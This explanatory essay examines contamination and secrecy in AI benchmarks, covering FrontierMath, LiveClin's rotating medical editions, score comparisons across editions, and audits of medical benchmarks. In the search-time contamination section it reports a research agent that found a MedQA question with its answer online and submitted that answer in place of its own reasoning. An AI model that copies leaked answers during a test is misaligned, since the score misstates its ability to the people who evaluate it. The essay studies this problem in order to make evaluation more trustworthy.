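In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online discussion, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept to it, but the problems that Epoch holds back provide some evidence. OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%) over two runs. Chance could explain that difference, but a model that had memorised the solutions would have solved far more than three of the 28.

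Secrecy also made errors harder to find. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. In May 2026, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It has 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, and Epoch has made twelve public.

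In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4. It also solved the last problem there that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.)

A score of 97.6% matches one wrong answer out of 41 or 42, so the model missed at most one of the problems that Epoch holds back. If Epoch still holds back 15 problems in this tier, the model solved at least 14 of them. OpenAI's access to the other solutions therefore can't explain the score.

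### What outsiders can verify

A tester can run a downloadable model on private computers, but a commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so testing it gives the developer the exact wording of the questions, though not the answer key. After several rounds of testing, the developer may also have many of its own models' answers, some of them correct. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or use this material, but outsiders can't see whether it complies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls its test set of unfamiliar games "Semi-Private", presumably because commercial developers' servers receive it.

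Outsiders who repeat a test may also get a different score for reasons unrelated to contamination. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of at least 25% when it announced o3-mini, an older model, but Epoch's own run gave 11%. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch said it didn't know how OpenAI had got the higher figure, and suggested that it might have used more computing, tools or a majority vote over several attempts. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same Semi-Private games differed even more, from 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software to 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning.

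Mathematicians can sometimes avoid secrecy by asking questions that nobody has answered. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom published 68 problems that were open in August 2026. A model solves one by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so there is no answer key to leak. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that part of a solution may still have been in the training data. Once somebody publishes a proof, later models could also be trained on it. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so a medical test still needs an answer key.

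### Access through an examining body

An examining body can let researchers use unpublished questions, as with the German licensing examinations. The researchers get professionally checked questions and candidates' results, and sign an agreement not to pass the questions on. They can't print the questions in their article, so readers have to trust their description. *Medmarks* criticises MedHELM, another suite of medical tests, because most of its datasets are proprietary and other researchers can't repeat the results.

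Candidates can still leak restricted questions. If 200 people see a question and each has a 1% chance of posting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

or 87%. Researchers who then send the questions to a commercial model expose them on a developer's servers, just like the owner of a secret test. The examining body can avoid this by allowing tests only of models that run on its own computers, but that usually excludes the leading ones.

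### How LiveClin replaces its questions

LiveMedBench adds forum cases every week. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead plan to replace their whole medical benchmark every January and July. They take their cases from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. For the first edition, they sampled 2,150 case reports from the first half of 2025, covering 72 groups of diseases.

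OpenAI's o3 turned each report into an opening scenario and three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions follow the patient from first examination to long-term care and introduce new facts and images. A second copy of o3 repeatedly checked the questions for flaws until it rated them all accurate and most of them demanding, and a third rejected flawed sets of questions. Doctors then compared the remaining questions with the original reports, and senior doctors reviewed their decisions. The 239 doctors worked about 1,772 hours and kept 1,822 sets. The researchers selected 1,407 of these, containing 6,605 questions.

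Wang and colleagues estimate that an edition takes about 11 days and costs $53,500, or roughly $8 per question, compared with about $270 per question for GPQA. In a separate trial, reviewing doctors accepted 92.5% of the questions written by doctors and 93.0% of those written by o3 with its critic. Of the doctors' questions, 38.5% were answered correctly by all three weak models, compared with 5.5% of o3's.

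The main score is the share of cases in which a model answers every question correctly. The best of the 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier, was o3 with 35.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 35.5%. These scores look lower than they would if each question counted separately. If a model has a chance a of answering any one question correctly, and its answers are independent, it gets a case with k questions right with probability

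aᵏ

The average case has 4.69 questions, and 0.80 to the power of 4.69 is about 0.35. The best models therefore answered up to about 80% of the questions correctly, or somewhat fewer if their mistakes were concentrated in the same cases. On a sample of 100 cases, o3 and GPT-5 did slightly better than specialists but worse than the most senior doctors.

The model that wrote the questions, o3, also scored highest, possibly because the questions contain cues like those in the Glianorex test. GPT-5 scored only 0.2 points lower, so any advantage particular to o3 was probably small. Doctors classed 84% of the cases as rare, and the common conditions among the rest had mostly been published because something about them was unusual. The score is therefore poor evidence of how a model would handle ordinary clinic cases.

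In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on cases from after its cutoff. The researchers attribute the drop to contamination and outdated knowledge. They had no model with a later cutoff as a control, so part of the drop could be because the recent cases were harder.

The schedule relies on a lag of six to eight months between the collection of a model's training data and the model's release. Developers have since shortened that lag. An edition from July 2026 would use case reports from January to June, and Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs until June 2026. The questions would be new to that model, but its training data could include many of the reports and their diagnoses.

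### Comparing one edition with the next

When all the questions change, a higher score may come from a better model or an easier edition. Let A₁ and A₂ be an old model's scores on the first and second editions, and B₂ a new model's score on the second. Then

B₂ − A₁ = (B₂ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₁)

After the questions are replaced, people usually compare the new model's score on the new questions with the old model's score on the old questions. The improvement is the difference between the two models' scores on the new questions, so measuring it requires running the old model again on those questions.

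Wang, Guo and colleagues do this for every edition. They also keep a smaller private set that changes each month, and their results for it show how a comparison without re-runs could mislead. GPT-4.1 scored 33.2% on the July 2025 set and 30.4% on the August set. A new model that scored 33.2% in August would seem no better than GPT-4.1 if compared with its July score, but would be 2.8 points ahead on the same questions. The scores of all nine models they tested rose by 1.3 or 1.4 points from the main set to the July set, then fell by 2.5 to 2.8 points in August. Such uniform changes are odd for sets of 140 items, where one item is worth 0.7 points, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

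The vendor may have withdrawn the old model before the re-run, or changed it under the same name. An old model was also trained on less information about recent medicine, so A₂ − A₁ depends on both the difficulty of the new edition and the model's age.

The alternative is to keep some questions in both editions. If the new model does 5 points better than the old one did on these shared questions, that gain can't be due to the new questions. But the shared questions have to stay secret for longer than the others. If they leak, the new model scores higher on them and seems to have improved more than it has. The test also needs enough shared questions, because a score near 70% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

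First Proof (2026), a test of research mathematics, uses neither safeguard in its headline comparison. Each batch has ten new problems, and the organisers publish everything after experts grade the answers. OpenAI's model solved seven in October 2026, two more than in the previous batch, and the organisers concluded that leading systems had improved. That is very likely true, but these scores are weak evidence for it. A model with the same 60% chance of solving each problem in both batches would solve at least two more in the second about a quarter of the time. The organisers had also introduced penalties for wrong answers, which may have changed which answers the systems submitted.

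### Finding the answer during the test

A model with web access can find a question and its answer while taking the test. Using questions written after the model's training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because even a question posted yesterday may already have an answer online. Epoch can safely allow web search on FrontierMath's private problems, where looking up published mathematics is part of the task. A model could much more easily look up the answer to a LiveClin case, since the original report is free to read and contains the diagnosis.

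*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of contamination on 6,803 medical questions from six benchmarks. Research agents are models that search the web repeatedly and read pages before they answer. The main experiments used Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, which records each search and page. In one example, the agent found a MedQA question with its answer on the homework site Chegg and gave that answer instead of following its own reasoning.

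The researchers looked for three grades of exposure:

- A search result's address suggested a benchmark or an exam site. A program compared addresses with a list of keywords.
- A page contained the question or its specific context without the answer. The researchers divided the longest run of characters shared by the page and the question by the question's length.
- A page contained the question almost word for word together with its answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro made this judgement.

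Suspicious web addresses turned up for 48% of the items, but the keywords included "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about liver function tests could have counted as suspicious. The agent found the actual answer for 618 items, or 9.1%. People who checked these detections on MedQA confirmed about 95% of them. On 160 Medbullets questions, DeepSeek made no false detections but missed about a sixth of the real ones.

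The last three columns of the table follow from the published counts and percentages. Implied inflation is the share of items whose answers were found online, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between those items and the others.

| Benchmark | Items | Answer found online | Accuracy on those (%) | Accuracy on the others (%) | Implied inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9 | 84.7 | 2.5 |
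| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6 | 94.4 | 0.2 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9 | 75.8 | 0.4 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1 | 91.1 | 0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100 | 23.3 | 1.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9 | 40.3 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions without a suspicious address, 20.8%. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can't have added more than about 2 points. The rest of the difference could be because the questions without suspicious addresses were harder.

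The estimates in the table may be too low. An agent probably searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across the leaked answer. If so, without the leak it would have scored lower on the questions whose answers it found than it did on the others. On MedMCQA, web search raised the agent's accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, and leaked answers could account for more than 2.5 points of that 14.8-point gain.

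Commercial agents differed widely in how often they found leaked answers. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu for none. Yet Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks can't have added much. Valyu seems to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. That didn't prevent leaks on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. The researchers found leaks for 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions according to their appendix, or 78% according to their main text.

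They recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of documents that excludes the test questions, and that companies publish the full record of searches. A closed collection makes comparisons fairer but removes much of what an agent would find in ordinary use. With the search record, a tester can let agents search the open web and then discard the questions whose answers turned up.

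### How often benchmarks take precautions

*MedCheck* is a checklist of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025; presented at a conference in 2026) applied it to 56 benchmarks. A language model proposed scores from each benchmark's public documents, and three researchers corrected the scores.

The audit reports that 49 of the 56 benchmarks (88%) fail to address contamination. Its appendix gives a different breakdown, in which 7% both look for contamination and act on it, 48% only look for it, and 45% don't mention it. So between four and seven of the benchmarks took adequate precautions. The audit also found no clear maintenance plan for 45 benchmarks, and no clear data audit or expert review for 31.

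A benchmark can get full marks for contamination even if models have been trained on its questions. It can earn those marks with a *canary string*, a unique code that lets developers recognise and remove its pages from their training data. This works only if developers filter for the code and nobody copies the questions without it. The checklist also gives marks for public data, and 55 of the 56 benchmarks offer public access. Chen and colleagues argue that their criteria generally support one another, but publishing the questions makes it harder to keep them out of training data.

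MedCheck gives full marks for a traceable source when a benchmark names it and adds details such as the platforms and the period of collection. Readers need to know more than that to interpret a score. Even the owner of a secret test could publish the following without revealing a question:

- who wrote the questions and the answer key, for what purpose, and which websites or documents they used
- when the questions, and any texts behind them, first became public
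- how the researchers selected questions, and how many they dropped for each reason
- who checked the key, and how often the checkers disagreed
- who has had access to the questions and solutions, including funders and the developers of models that have taken the test
- the exact version of each model, its stated cutoff and the date of the test
- whether the model could search the web, with the search record if it could
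- the matching rule and text collection behind any check for contamination
- separate scores for each source and edition, with the results of people and earlier models on the same questions
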